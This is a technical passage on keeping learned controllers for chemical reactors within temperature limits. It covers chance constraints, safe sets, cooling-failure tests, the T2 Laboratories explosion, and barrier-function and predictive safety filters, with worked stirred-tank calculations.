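The last row is closest to a plant's safety problem. The reactor runs one reaction that gives off heat and another that absorbs it, and the policy sets the feed rate and the jacket temperature. Pan and colleagues limited the reactor to 420 K "due to safety reasons" and its contents to 800 litres. They lowered the target to 90% because these limits were harder to meet. Even with the backoff, 9% of the simulated batches exceeded 420 K. The controller also acted only every 24 minutes, and the study defines the limit only at those steps. The T2 reactor burst in less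 time than that, ten minutes after the operator reported trouble.

Both of these 2020 studies tested their policies under roughly the conditions used to train them. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, addressed the mismatch between the training model and the real plant. They trained their policy on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They fitted this model to 32 simulated batches of algae producing the pigment lutein, and penalized the policy for entering states where the model was uncertain. They then tested the policy on a separate simulation built from the process equations, which stood in for the real plant.

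The initial backoffs came from a formula that holds for any probability distribution with a known variance, which makes it extremely cautious. With a total allowed violation probability of 0.1% divided among three constraints, it gives a backoff of about 55 standard deviations, whereas a normal distribution would need about 3.4. If the stirred tank's temperature had a standard deviation of 1 K, a 55 K margin would put the tightened limit at 315 K, far below the operating target of 350 K. The backoffs were therefore multiplied by factors between 0 and 1, tuned by simulation.

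The learned policy stayed within the limits in all 500 test runs. A fixed plan, optimised in advance without allowing for uncertainty, scored about 9% higher on the production objective but stayed within the limits in only 5 to 7% of runs. Model predictive control did so in 15%. The comparison with predictive control overstates the learned policy's advantage, because the predictive controller planned as if there were no uncertainty, and the paper acknowledges that better versions exist. Predictive control can also use backoffs, and *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) adds them to allow for disturbances, model mismatch and errors in estimating the state of the plant.

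The result also falls short of its 99.9% target. Mowbray and colleagues list a lower bound of 1.0, but 500 runs without a violation are only enough to show about 99.1% at 99% confidence. Showing 99.9% at the same confidence would take about 4,600 such runs. Mowbray and colleagues also caution that performance would probably suffer if a batch started outside the range of initial states they assumed.

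Running more simulations would not reveal an error that the simulator shares with the policy. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a model, such as a reaction rate known to within 10%, from doubt about whether the model has the right structure. A simulator of the Louisville reactor that left out the sugar's decomposition could have been run a million times with different parameters without ever producing the explosion.

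### How a permitted probability gets used up

An optimiser that is allowed to break a limit 1% of the time will use that allowance if doing so lowers the cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one action costs nothing and always fails, and another costs 1 unit and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the lowest-cost acceptable policy chooses the failing action half the time, although 50% success was available. Likewise, when a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target with 60% probability, the standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. The equivalent in a reactor would be to let a few runs overheat because cooling them costs too much.

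Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by minimising the cost of the safe runs only. This lowers the average cost of the robot's successful trips from 21.8 units to 19.7. The change suits irreversible failures such as an aircraft crash, where the fuel saved should not count as a benefit, but it does not reduce the permitted probability of failure.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, address the problem of testing many policies on the same data. Each run starts with a budget for safety costs, and their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run to calculate the probability of exceeding that budget from each state and remaining budget. Where the data leave the behaviour of the process uncertain, the algorithm assumes the worst case consistent with the data. At a stated confidence, the resulting bounds hold for every policy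 compared, including one chosen after seeing the data. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of its best guess. The theory requires a finite list of states and actions, but a reactor's temperature and concentration vary continuously. Lu and Yi tested their algorithms on artificial problems and on energy storage in a small model power grid.

### What 99% means over a year

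A plant that runs 300 batches a year, each with a 99% probability of staying within its limits, will average three violations a year. If the batches are independent, the chance of a year without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 99.9% per batch, that chance rises to 74%. Raising it to 99% would require a violation rate of about one in 30,000 batches. Supporting that rate at 99% confidence would take roughly 137,000 simulated runs without a violation, which is feasible on a computer but shows only how the policy behaves in the simulator.

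Real batches are not fully independent, because a fouled cooling jacket or a badly calibrated sensor affects many in a row. The expected number of violations would still be three a year, but they would come in clusters, so more years would have none and some would have many more than three.

Whether three violations a year are acceptable depends on what the limit protects. If it protects product quality, the plant can rework or discard three batches. The nitrate and pigment limits in the bioreactor studies are quality limits, although Petsagkourakis and colleagues present their method as suitable for safety-critical tasks. If the limit marks the point where a vessel may rupture, even one violation in ten years is intolerable. Engineers could still use the method for an operating limit set well below the trip point. A violation would then usually lead to an alarm or a demand on the protective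 system, and engineers would have to count those demands when designing that system.

Continuous plants pose a further difficulty because their runs have no fixed end. If the stirred tank had a 99.99% chance of staying below 370 K in each 20-minute period, and the periods were independent, its chance of a year without a violation would be about 7%, and that chance would fall towards zero as the run continued. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), finding policies for joint probabilities over an unlimited time without overly cautious approximations is "still an open challenge".

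### The conditions behind a hard guarantee

Supporters of probabilistic methods can reply that hard guarantees have conditions too. A controller can be proved to keep a tank at or below 370 K only if the process follows a given model and the disturbances stay within given bounds, such as a feed temperature between 345 and 355 K. If the simulated disturbances follow a bell curve, which has no upper bound, no controller can guarantee that a hard constraint is met, so Mowbray and colleagues instead require theirs to hold with a set probability.

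Common problems such as fouling can also make the model wrong. If fouling reduces heat transfer by 10% while the stirred tank is balanced at 350 K, the jacket's cooling falls from 104.6 to 94.1 K/min. The tank then starts to heat at about 10 K/min, while the model still predicts a steady temperature. A proof that assumes a clean jacket no longer applies.

For a rupture limit, a hard guarantee is better than a probabilistic one. It permits no violations while its conditions hold, so the optimiser cannot accept some risk of rupture in exchange for better performance. Operators can also check many of the conditions directly, by measuring the feed temperature or testing the jacket. It is much harder to check that the simulator gave rare combinations of disturbances the right probabilities.

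The constraint must also be possible to meet. At 360 K, the tank can already be heating too fast for even the coldest permitted coolant to keep it below the 370 K limit. A controller that checks only the current temperature would not detect this, so a hard constraint has to keep the tank inside its safe set, the states from which some sequence of permitted actions can still keep it within the limit.

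## Which states are safe: when a limit can still be respected

The stirred tank is within its limit whenever its temperature is at or below 370 K. The safe set is smaller than the set of states within the limit, because it excludes those from which the temperature will exceed 370 K whatever the controller does.

### Within the limit now, and able to stay there

Control theorists define the safe set one step at a time. Let x be the state of the tank, and let f(x, Tc) be its state one control step later, after six seconds with the coolant at Tc. A set S of states within the limit is control invariant if it meets this condition:

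For every x in S, some Tc between 280 and 320 K puts f(x, Tc) in S.

The next state is also in S, so the controller again has an acceptable coolant temperature to choose, and this continues for as long as the tank runs. The safe set is the largest set with this property. A smaller control invariant set protects the tank just as well but excludes some safe states.

At 360 K and 0.5 mol/L, the tank heats up at 32 K/min even with the coolant at its 280 K minimum. Integrating the two balances shows that the tank passes the 370 K limit after about 10 seconds, before the reaction has used up enough A to stop the heating. The temperature peaks near 428 K some 10 seconds later, when almost all the A is gone. Warmer coolant would only make the tank cross the limit sooner, so this state is outside the safe set even though it is 10 K below the limit.

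The next table repeats the calculation for other starting states, always with the coolant held at 280 K.

| Starting temperature | Starting concentration | Initial change | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 0.5 mol/L | −42 K/min | Cools |
| 350 K | 0.9 mol/L | +42 K/min | Passes 370 K after about 10 s |
| 358 K | 0.5 mol/L | +12 K/min | Peaks just below 360 K, then cools |
| 359 K | 0.5 mol/L | +21 K/min | Passes 370 K after about 17 s |
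| 360 K | 0.5 mol/L | +32 K/min | Passes 370 K after about 10 s |
| 360 K | 0.3 mol/L | −52 K/min | Cools |

Temperature alone doesn't determine whether a state is safe. At 350 K, the normal operating temperature, the tank is safe with 0.5 mol/L of A and unsafe with 0.9 mol/L. A rising temperature doesn't always mean the tank is unsafe, since at 358 K it heats up for a while and then recovers. With 0.5 mol/L of A, the edge of the safe set lies between 358 and 359 K, so a trip at 365 K that only applied full cooling would act too late.

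The edge of the safe set also depends on the condition of the equipment. If fouling reduces heat transfer through the jacket by 10%, the tank that recovered from 358 K instead heats at 28 K/min and passes the limit within 15 seconds. To allow for such differences, engineers use a robust safe set. They list the disturbances they want to withstand, such as a range of feed temperatures, and require that each state in the set have a single action that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance on the list. The robust set is smaller because the controller has to act before the disturbance is known.

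### Computing the set

For a model with two states, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2020), in *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems*, describe an algorithm that treats the problem as a map of one-way roads. For the stirred tank, it would work like this:

1. Divide all the states within the limit into rectangular cells, each covering a small range of concentration and temperature.
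2. Use the model to find which cells the tank can reach from each cell in one step, trying coolant temperatures across the permitted range. Draw an arrow to each of them.
3. Discard every cell from which all arrows lead out of the region.
4. Check the remaining cells again, because some of them may have had arrows only to cells that have just gone. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. Split the surviving cells into smaller ones and start again from step 2.

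If the cells are fine enough, the first pass removes the states that must cross 370 K within six seconds. The state at 360 K and 0.5 mol/L remains after that pass because the tank only reaches 364 K in six seconds. The second pass removes it because the first pass already removed the state it moves to.

Each cell covers a range of states, and the algorithm keeps the whole cell if any of them can stay within the limits. The result therefore contains the entire safe set plus some states that will eventually break the limits. Decardi-Nelson and Liu prove that this extra region shrinks to nothing as the cells get smaller, but any real calculation stops at a finite cell size. They warn that such an outer approximation isn't itself control invariant, so a controller that relied on it could let the tank reach a state from which it can't be kept within the limits.

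For control, the paper recommends an inner approximation, which lies wholly inside the safe set. Its algorithm obtains one by assuming a small error in every predicted state and stopping once splitting the cells further changes the set by less than that error. In the paper's examples, the algorithm checks each cell by sampling ten points near its edges and five control values. Sampling can miss a point that behaves differently from its neighbours. Interval arithmetic, which the paper mentions as an alternative, covers every point in the cell because it calculates with whole ranges of values.

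### Why large plants are out of reach

With 128 divisions per state, each added state multiplies the number of grid cells by 128. A model with two states has about 16,000 cells, one with three has 2.1 million, and one with four has 268 million. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022) put the practical maximum for their standard algorithm at four states in *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems*. At the same resolution, a grid for the 24 quantities that the AI on the Kawasaki crude oil unit keeps steady would need more than 10⁵⁰ cells.

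Even for the stirred tank, whether a state is safe can depend on a third variable, the current coolant temperature. The calculations above assume that the coolant can drop to 280 K at once. If it starts at 300 K and can change by only 2 K per step, a tank at 358 K, which recovered in those calculations, passes 370 K in about nine seconds. Adding coolant temperature as a variable makes the grid 128 times larger.

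Splitting the plant into parts can reduce the computation. Decardi-Nelson and Liu did this for three reactors in series, where each reactor affects the next but not the one before. They computed a set for each part, joined the sets, and removed doubtful cells by checking them against the full model. This took about four hours for a model with six states, which the standard algorithm could not handle. The example is an easier test of temperature safety than it sounds, because the model holds the reactors at constant temperature and so cannot run away. The result is also an outer approximation. Many plants recycle heat or material from later stages to earlier ones, which breaks the one-way pattern the method relies on.

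Other approximations are faster but miss some of the safe states. Engineers can restrict the set to a simple shape, such as a box or an ellipse, and look for the largest one that works. They can also treat the influence of neighbouring equipment as an unknown disturbance, which lets them analyse each vessel separately but assumes that the disturbance is always as bad as possible. Or they can choose a backup controller and count a state as safe only if that controller can recover from it. The results in the table above come from a simple backup, coolant held at 280 K, and required one simulation per state instead of a search over all possible actions.

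### Training a policy inside the safe set

Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, used a precomputed safe set to train policies for the stirred tank, with their tighter temperature limits of 345 to 355 K. The safe set covered that whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range, and a hotter tank had to contain less A to be in the set. At 355 K, for example, the temperature calculated from the balances rises even with the coldest coolant if the tank holds more than about 0.51 mol/L of A.

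Every simulated training run started from a state inside the set. The policy received a reward of 10,000 for each step that ended inside the set and −1,000 for each step that ended outside. After a step outside, the simulator returned the tank to its previous state so that the policy could try again. Continuing the run would have taught the policy little, because no action can bring the tank back once it has left the largest safe set.

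After 10,000 training runs, twenty policies trained this way left the set in 8.42% of test runs on average. Policies trained without the set, on the same number of runs, left it in 34.30%. Their training had included starting states from which no policy could have respected the limits. With 50,000 training runs, the two rates fell to 4.84% and 14.58%, so policies trained without the set still left it more often after 50,000 runs than policies trained with it did after 10,000.

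All twenty policies were trained with the same procedure, but in 10,000 test runs each, the best failed 2 times and the worst 1,390 times. Knowing the safe set made training more efficient but did not make the trained policies safe.

A program called a safety supervisor sits between the policy and the tank. At each step, it predicts the next state from the proposed coolant temperature and lets the action through if that state is in the set of safe states. Otherwise, it retrains the policy on the spot until the policy proposes an acceptable action. If this takes too many attempts, the supervisor uses an action from a table prepared in advance. One policy, which had failed in 7.91% of runs on its own, stayed inside the set in all 10,000 runs under supervision. The retraining also reduced its failure rate without the supervisor to 0.02%.

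That study assumed a perfect model. In their longer study, Bo and colleagues added disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L in feed concentration and 2 K in feed temperature, and replaced the safe set with a robust one. Policies trained with the robust set failed in 6.41% of runs. The supervisor now searched for the worst disturbance that could follow each proposed action, and again kept all 10,000 runs inside the set. When it checked only a prediction without disturbances, 28 runs left the set.

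The search took 0.2 seconds on average, well within the six-second control step. One retraining update needed ten searches, or about two seconds, so the supervisor had time for two updates before it had to use the table. However, a safety function requires the supervisor to finish on time at every step, which an average time cannot guarantee.

Bo and colleagues also prove that the supervised policy never leaves the set. Their proof allows unlimited retraining at each step, which is impossible in a real plant, so in practice the guarantee depends on having a safe action in the table for every state in the set. The tank must also start inside the set, and the disturbances must stay within their assumed bounds. The tank was simulated with the same equations used to compute the set, so the perfect record is no evidence of how the method would perform on a real reactor. A real supervisor would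 also need to know the concentration at every step, but plants often measure concentration slowly or estimate it from other readings.

More recent work has focused on computing the set for harder models. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) computes inner and outer approximations of this set for models that combine known equations with a neural network that corrects their errors. Such models suit chemical plants, where engineers can rarely write equations for every effect, but the set is only as reliable as the network's corrections.

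*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the grid by training a backup policy and counting a state as safe if the policy can bring the system from there to a small region already known to be safe. With three seconds allowed for the return, the resulting set covered 98.18% of the safe points found by a conventional grid calculation. The test used a simple vehicle model at a fixed speed, for which a grid calculation was still practical. On a large plant, no such calculation would be available to measure how much of the safe set the method had missed.

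### If the cooling failed now

Membership of the safe set assumes that the controller can still cool the tank. Engineers often apply a stricter test to batch reactors, which operators fill, run and empty one batch at a time. They calculate the temperature the contents would reach if cooling failed at this moment and all the accumulated reactant then reacted. With no heat escaping and no further feed, this is:

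T_cf = T + (−ΔH/(ρCp)) c

For the mixture in the worked example, T_cf = T + 209.2 c. At 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, T_cf is about 455 K, 85 K above the limit. That state is still well inside the safe set, because coolant at 280 K would cool the tank at 42 K/min. The stirred tank is therefore safe in normal operation only while its cooling works. To pass the test at 350 K, it could hold no more than about 0.096 mol/L of A.

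Many batch processes can meet such a condition because operators add one reactant gradually, so that it reacts about as fast as it arrives. If the cooling fails, they stop the feed, and only the small amount already in the vessel can still react. A learned controller that sets the feed rate could be constrained to keep T_cf ≤ 370 K at every step. If the vessel is too cold, the reaction slows and feed accumulates, which this constraint would detect but a limit on the measured temperature would miss. A mixture at 330 K with 0.4 mol/L of unreacted feed could reach 414 K, whereas one at 350 K with 0.05 mol/L could reach only 360 K.

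The test needs the heat of reaction and the amount of unreacted material, but not the reaction rate, which is often harder to measure. It therefore does not show how quickly the temperature would rise. It also counts only the reactions engineers know about. If T_cf is high enough to start a second reaction, the heat from that reaction adds to the heat from the first.

### T2 Laboratories, 2007

The explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida happened this way. Operators ran the process through an ordinary computerised control system with no AI, and the CSB found no evidence that the system had malfunctioned or that the operator had made a mistake.

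The reactor held about 9,300 litres. Operators put in all the ingredients for the first stage at the start of the batch, including blocks of sodium metal, so they could not hold back any of the reactant if something went wrong. They heated the mixture until the sodium melted at about 99 °C and started the stirrer. At about 149 °C they turned off the heating, because the reaction now produced enough heat to continue by itself. At about 182 °C the control system was due to start cooling the reactor by injecting water into the jacket in bursts and letting it boil away.

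On 19 December 2007 the temperature kept rising after that point. CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. It listed several single faults that could have caused this, including a failed valve, a blocked water pipe, mineral scale and a faulty temperature reading, but did not settle on one. The agency's press release, *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), names a blocked water pipe or a failed valve as likely. The jacket had one water supply, and the operator had no immediate backup. The cooling system could remove more than ten times as much heat as the heating system could supply, but only when it had water. The reactor was only 17 °C below the temperature at which an unwanted and far more violent second reaction began between the sodium and the solvent.

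The company's owners probably didn't know about this second reaction. One of them had run about 110 trial batches in a one-litre vessel, but never above 193 °C, about 6 °C too cool to set it off. A safe set computed from those trials would not have accounted for the reaction, so it would have been much too large. The company had also had warnings when three of the first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly. It adjusted the recipe each time and later increased the batch size by a third, with no record of a new hazard analysis.

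CSB then ran the same recipe in small sealed test cells without cooling. The intended reaction alone heated the mixture enough to start the second one, so the process would have failed the cooling-failure test. At its fastest, the second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300 °C per minute and the pressure by about 2,200 bar per minute, and it burst the cells.

The reactor had a rupture disc in a four-inch vent pipe, set to burst at 400 psig (28 bar). The owner who sized it had considered only the hydrogen given off in normal operation. According to CSB, once the second reaction had begun, a relief device set at that pressure was unlikely to save the reactor, whatever its size. The same disc set at 75 psig (5 bar) would probably have prevented the explosion. It would have opened during the first reaction, when the solvent and one of the reactants could still boil off and carry heat out.

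## Safety filters: correcting an action before it reaches the plant

Knowing which states are safe does not keep a tank in them, because a trained policy can still propose a coolant temperature that takes it out. The supervisor that Bo and colleagues built for the stirred tank dealt with this by retraining the policy until it proposed something acceptable. A safety filter changes the action instead. It sends the plant the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If Tp is the proposed coolant temperature, the filter solves this problem at every control step:

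minimise |v − Tp| over all v from 280 to 320 K that keep the tank in the safe set

If Tp is itself permitted, the smallest possible distance is zero and the command passes unchanged.

The filter uses only the policy's output, so the same filter can check a neural network, a language-model agent or a person. Engineers can therefore verify one fixed filter and still change the policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver, and point out that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well.

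The difficulty is deciding which values of v keep the tank in the safe set, because a stored grid of safe states is practical only for very small models. Control barrier functions restrict how fast the process may approach its limit. Predictive safety filters search for a complete plan that leads back to safe conditions.

### Control barrier functions

Let h = 370 − T, the number of kelvin left before the tank reaches its limit. The barrier condition is:

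dh/dt ≥ −a h

In terms of temperature, the condition is dT/dt ≤ a (370 − T), where the engineer chooses the positive constant a. With a = 1 per minute, a tank 20 K below the limit may heat at up to 20 K/min, a tank 5 K below it at up to 5 K/min, and a tank at the limit not at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h stays at or above h(0) e^(−at), which never reaches zero, so the tank never exceeds 370 K.

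Substituting the tank's energy balance for dT/dt turns this into a bound on the coolant. With a = 1, the terms in T that do not involve the jacket or the reaction combine to 20, and the result is:

Tc ≤ T + (20 − 209.2 k(T) c) / 2.092

The filter then sends the lower of the proposed temperature and this bound. It needs no search because it has only one condition to meet. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar closed formula for actions with several components.

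Suppose the policy proposes 300 K in each of these states:

| Tank temperature | Concentration | Highest coolant temperature allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 0.5 mol/L | 309.6 K | 300 K passes unchanged |
| 355 K | 0.5 mol/L | 293.5 K | Lowered to 293.5 K |
| 360 K | 0.5 mol/L | 269.4 K | Plant cannot supply it |
| 350 K | 0.9 mol/L | 269.6 K | Plant cannot supply it |

The last two states are outside the safe set, yet h is 10 K in one and 20 K in the other. The filter would detect the problem only when no available coolant could solve it. h is a poor choice because it measures the distance to the temperature limit but doesn't account for the unreacted material that could heat the tank past that limit.

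Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if every state with h ≥ 0 has an available action that meets the condition. Yang and colleagues use a definition that allows the action to be any real number, so 370 − T qualifies because cold enough coolant would always work. It no longer qualifies once the coolant temperature can't go below 280 K.

Adjusting a does not help. With a = 10, the filter allows coolant temperatures up to about 312 K when the tank is at 360 K and 0.5 mol/L, so the proposed 300 K passes and the tank heats at 74 K/min. If the concentration is still 0.5 mol/L when the tank reaches 365 K, the limit has dropped to about 256 K, but the coolant cannot go below 280 K. A smaller a makes the filter act earlier but does not change the coolant's minimum temperature.

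A better choice for this tank is:

h = 370 − T − 30c

The concentration cannot be negative, so h ≥ 0 still implies T ≤ 370. The weight of 30 comes from trial calculations with the two balances. With a = 1, the coolant bound becomes:

Tc ≤ T − (10 + 179.2 k(T) c) / 2.092

At the normal operating point of 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, the bound is 302.4 K, so the filter allows the usual 300 K. In every state with h ≥ 0 and a tank temperature between 300 and 370 K, the bound is at least about 288 K, so the cooling system can always meet it with 8 K to spare. The two problem states in the table now have a negative h, which correctly marks them as outside the protected region. The new barrier also excludes some safe states, such as 358 K and 0.5 mol/L, from which full cooling would still bring the tank back.

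Trial calculations like these are feasible with two states, but for a large plant, finding a valid h is about as hard as computing the safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by reusing the backup simulations that define its safe set. Its h is the smallest margin to the limit during the simulated return to safety, or negative if the return fails. For the stirred tank with full cooling as the backup, h would be about 10 K at 358 K and 0.5 mol/L, because the temperature peaks just below 360 K. At 359 K, h would be negative.

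In theory, a filter built this way can always find an action that meets the condition from any state where h ≥ 0, because the backup controller's own action does. It requires more computation because each point on the simulated path adds a separate inequality. In a test on a simulated quadrotor with three position limits, the filter had to satisfy 312 inequalities and took 0.82 milliseconds per decision.

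### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter searches for a new plan at each step. Applied to the stirred tank, with x(i) as the state i steps ahead and f as the model, the filter chooses N coolant temperatures to:

minimise |Tc(0) − Tp|

subject to, for i = 0 to N − 1:

x(i+1) = f(x(i), Tc(i))

T(i) ≤ 370 and 280 ≤ Tc(i) ≤ 320

with x(0) equal to the measured state and x(N) inside a terminal region

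The problem resembles model predictive control, but its objective contains only the first move. The other moves are included to check that, after this action, the tank could still return to a region known to be safe. This terminal region comes with a controller that keeps the process within its limits indefinitely once the process is inside the region. For the stirred tank, the region T + 30c ≤ 370 would work, because holding the coolant at 280 K keeps the tank inside it.

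Planning ahead recovers some of the states that the barrier function excluded. A tank at 358 K with 0.5 mol/L starts outside the terminal region. Under full cooling, its temperature peaks near 359.5 K and it enters the region after about 21 seconds, so a plan of four six-second steps is valid. At 360 K with the same concentration, no plan of any length works.

The filter's guarantee rests on an argument called recursive feasibility:

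1. Suppose the filter found a valid plan of N moves at the previous step and applied the first one.
2. If the model is exact, the tank is now in the state that the plan predicted.
3. The other N − 1 moves still respect the limits and still end in the terminal region. At least one valid plan of length N − 1 therefore exists.
4. The filter first looks for a new plan of full length. If there is none, it looks for one of length N − 1, which step 3 guarantees, and then N − 2 at the following step if necessary.
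5. After at most N steps without a new full-length plan, the tank is in the terminal region and the terminal controller takes over.

One valid plan at the start is therefore enough to protect the tank from then on. If the terminal controller also keeps the process inside the terminal region, as full cooling does here, the filter can add one more step of that controller's action to the end of the old plan, so it always has a full-length plan.

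The argument assumes that the tank starts in a state from which a valid plan exists and that the terminal controller works as specified. It also assumes that the filter has access to the full state, the cooling system carries out the commands, and the calculation finishes in time. Finally, it assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly.

To relax this last premise, Wabersich and Zeilinger plan against limits that are stricter for later steps, where prediction errors have had longer to build up. If each limit is scaled to 1, the plan must stay below 1 − ε(i) at step i, where:

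ε(i) = ε (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

Here ε is the tightening one step ahead, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could correct a deviation from the plan. Their example uses ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which tightens the limits by 2% one step ahead and by 38% at step 20. They prove that for every ε, the filter works if the model error stays below some bound. The probability that the system stays within its limits is then at least the probability that the error stays below that bound. The theorem does not give the bound. They suggest finding it by running simulations with ever smaller errors until all of them stay within the limits, so in practice this guarantee has the same weaknesses as any claim based on a finite number of simulations.

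In the test, a learning algorithm had to swing a simulated pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. It succeeded after eight attempts, totaling 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. A pendulum is a much simpler case than a chemical plant because it has only two states, both easy to measure.

### Switching to a backup, or blending with one

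A simpler filter chooses between two actions. It predicts where the proposed action would take the process and simulates the backup controller from there. If the backup can recover the process, the proposed action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes control immediately. This needs one simulation per step and no optimisation, but the corrections are abrupt. If the policy proposes 306 K when 305 K would be safe, the filter applies the backup's 280 K.

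*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares its barrier filter with a switching method called model predictive shielding. On the quadrotor, both stayed within the limit in every test run, but the average position error was 1.99 m with switching and 0.59 m with the barrier filter. On a simulated ground vehicle, 2.2% of runs with switching broke a limit.

The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) moves the proposed action towards the backup controller's action only as far as necessary. It chooses the action closest to the proposed one that would still let the backup recover under the worst model consistent with the data. Because the noise may be unbounded, the filter guarantees safety only with a certain probability and over a fixed number of steps.

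Blending mixes the two controllers in proportions that depend on the state:

action = β × backup action + (1 − β) × policy action

Blending the backup's action with the policy's can still give an unsafe action. At 355 K and 0.5 mol/L, the barrier that includes concentration allows coolant up to 289.3 K. If the backup's output is 280 K and the policy's is 320 K, an equal blend gives 300 K, which is too warm. The backup would need a weight of at least 77% to meet the limit.

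*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) tested blending on a simulated 10-litre stirred tank. The controller set the feed and the heat flow every three minutes to hold a product's concentration at its target. The permitted ranges included 50 to 200 °C for the reactor and 50 to 150 °C for the jacket. The backup was a model predictive controller that planned an hour ahead with slightly wrong parameters. It had a weight of at least 99.9% at the start of training, and a second neural network learned to adjust that weight.

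| Controller | Failed runs among the first 100 in training (average of five repeats) |
|---|---|
| Blend of policy and backup | 0 |
| Backup alone | 0 |
| Backup plus an unrestricted learned correction | 3.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 99.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a bound on average violations | 100 |

The result is good evidence that a policy can learn on a reactor without damaging it if a competent backup controller runs the reactor at first. It doesn't show that blending the two adds safety, because the backup had no failures on its own. The blend did perform better after training, holding the concentration closer to its target than the backup did and scoring higher than standard reinforcement learning.

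The model error in the reactor test also made the test easier than an error in the other direction would have. The simulated plant differed from the backup's model by 10% in the rate of one reaction and by 5% in the temperature sensitivity of another. Because temperature sensitivity appears in an exponent, the 5% difference slows the second reaction by roughly two-thirds at 130 °C. That reaction gives off the most heat per mole of the three in the model, so the plant heated less than the backup's model predicted.

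Blending also gives weaker protection than a filter. The network that sets β learns to maximise reward, with no separate requirement to stay within the limits. Tian and colleagues prove that β falls to zero as the policy approaches the best possible one, and they present this as an advantage because the backup then no longer limits the policy's performance. In a plant, the finished controller may therefore be the policy alone, with no backup even in rare states. An engineer who wants a lasting safeguard would have to set a minimum for β or put a filter after the blend.

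### When the model or the measurements are wrong

All of these filters depend on predictions from a model, and a real plant drifts away from its model. Suppose fouling reduces the jacket's heat transfer by 10% and the tank is at 355 K with 0.5 mol/L, on the edge of the protected region T + 30c ≤ 370. The filter's model still has a clean jacket, so the filter allows coolant at 289.3 K. The jacket cools the tank by 13.7 K/min less than predicted, and the tank leaves the region, although coolant at 280 K would have kept it inside.

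Engineers usually handle this by designing the filter for the worst jacket they expect. Replacing 2.092 with 1.883 in the coolant bound lowers the bound from 289.3 to 282 K in this state. Along the whole edge of the region, the bound stays just above 280 K, so the plant can still meet it. At the normal operating point, however, the bound drops from 302.4 to 297.1 K. While the jacket is clean, the policy can no longer use the 300 K coolant that holds the tank steady there, so it has to run the tank at a different point.

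Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the margin needed when a system learns both the model and the barrier from data. Their condition requires the average value of h at the next step to be at least a set fraction of its present value, 95% in their experiments. For the real system to meet it, the model's prediction must exceed the requirement by at least:

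L × (error in the predicted average state + error in the predicted spread)

L is the most that h can change per unit change in the state. If h = 370 − T, L is 1, so errors of 0.5 K in the average and 0.2 K in the spread require a margin of 0.7 K. The formula is useful only with a reliable bound on those errors. Even then, it limits the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, which is weaker than a hard constraint.

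The basic predictive filter cannot produce an action if the process drifts into a state where no valid plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation that penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it, so it always has a solution, and it steers the process back towards states where the original filter works. This is far better than stopping with an error message, but it may not be able to recover a reactor that is already running away.

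The backup controller can also be wrong. Tian and colleagues varied the mismatch between real and assumed parameters in a simulation of blood glucose control, not in the reactor. Failures appeared only when the real parameters were about three-eighths of their assumed values or less. The backup caused all of these failures because its own model was inaccurate.

None of these margins covers a reaction that is missing from the model, like the second one at T2 Laboratories.

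Unmeasured concentrations cause a related problem. Take h = 370 − T and a reactor at 355 K. If the filter assumes a concentration of 0.5 mol/L when the tank holds 0.6, it allows coolant as warm as 293.5 K. The correct bound is about 14 K lower, at about 279 K, which is slightly colder than the plant can supply.

*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) notes that predictive filters typically need the full state, and proposes one that works from partial measurements. A simpler precaution is to assume the highest concentration consistent with the readings. The heating from the reaction, which the bound depends on, can also be estimated by subtracting the known effects of the feed and the jacket from the measured rate of temperature change. This works only if the temperature sensor is fast and the jacket model is right. Fouling would make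 the estimate too high, because the calculation would add back cooling that the jacket did not provide.

### Delays, failed calculations and lost production

The barrier condition applies at every instant, but the controller acts only every six seconds. When the tank is at 355 K and 0.5 mol/L, coolant at 293.5 K lets it heat at exactly the permitted 15 K/min. Six seconds later, the tank is near 357 K and heating at about 21 K/min, but the condition now permits only about 13 K/min.

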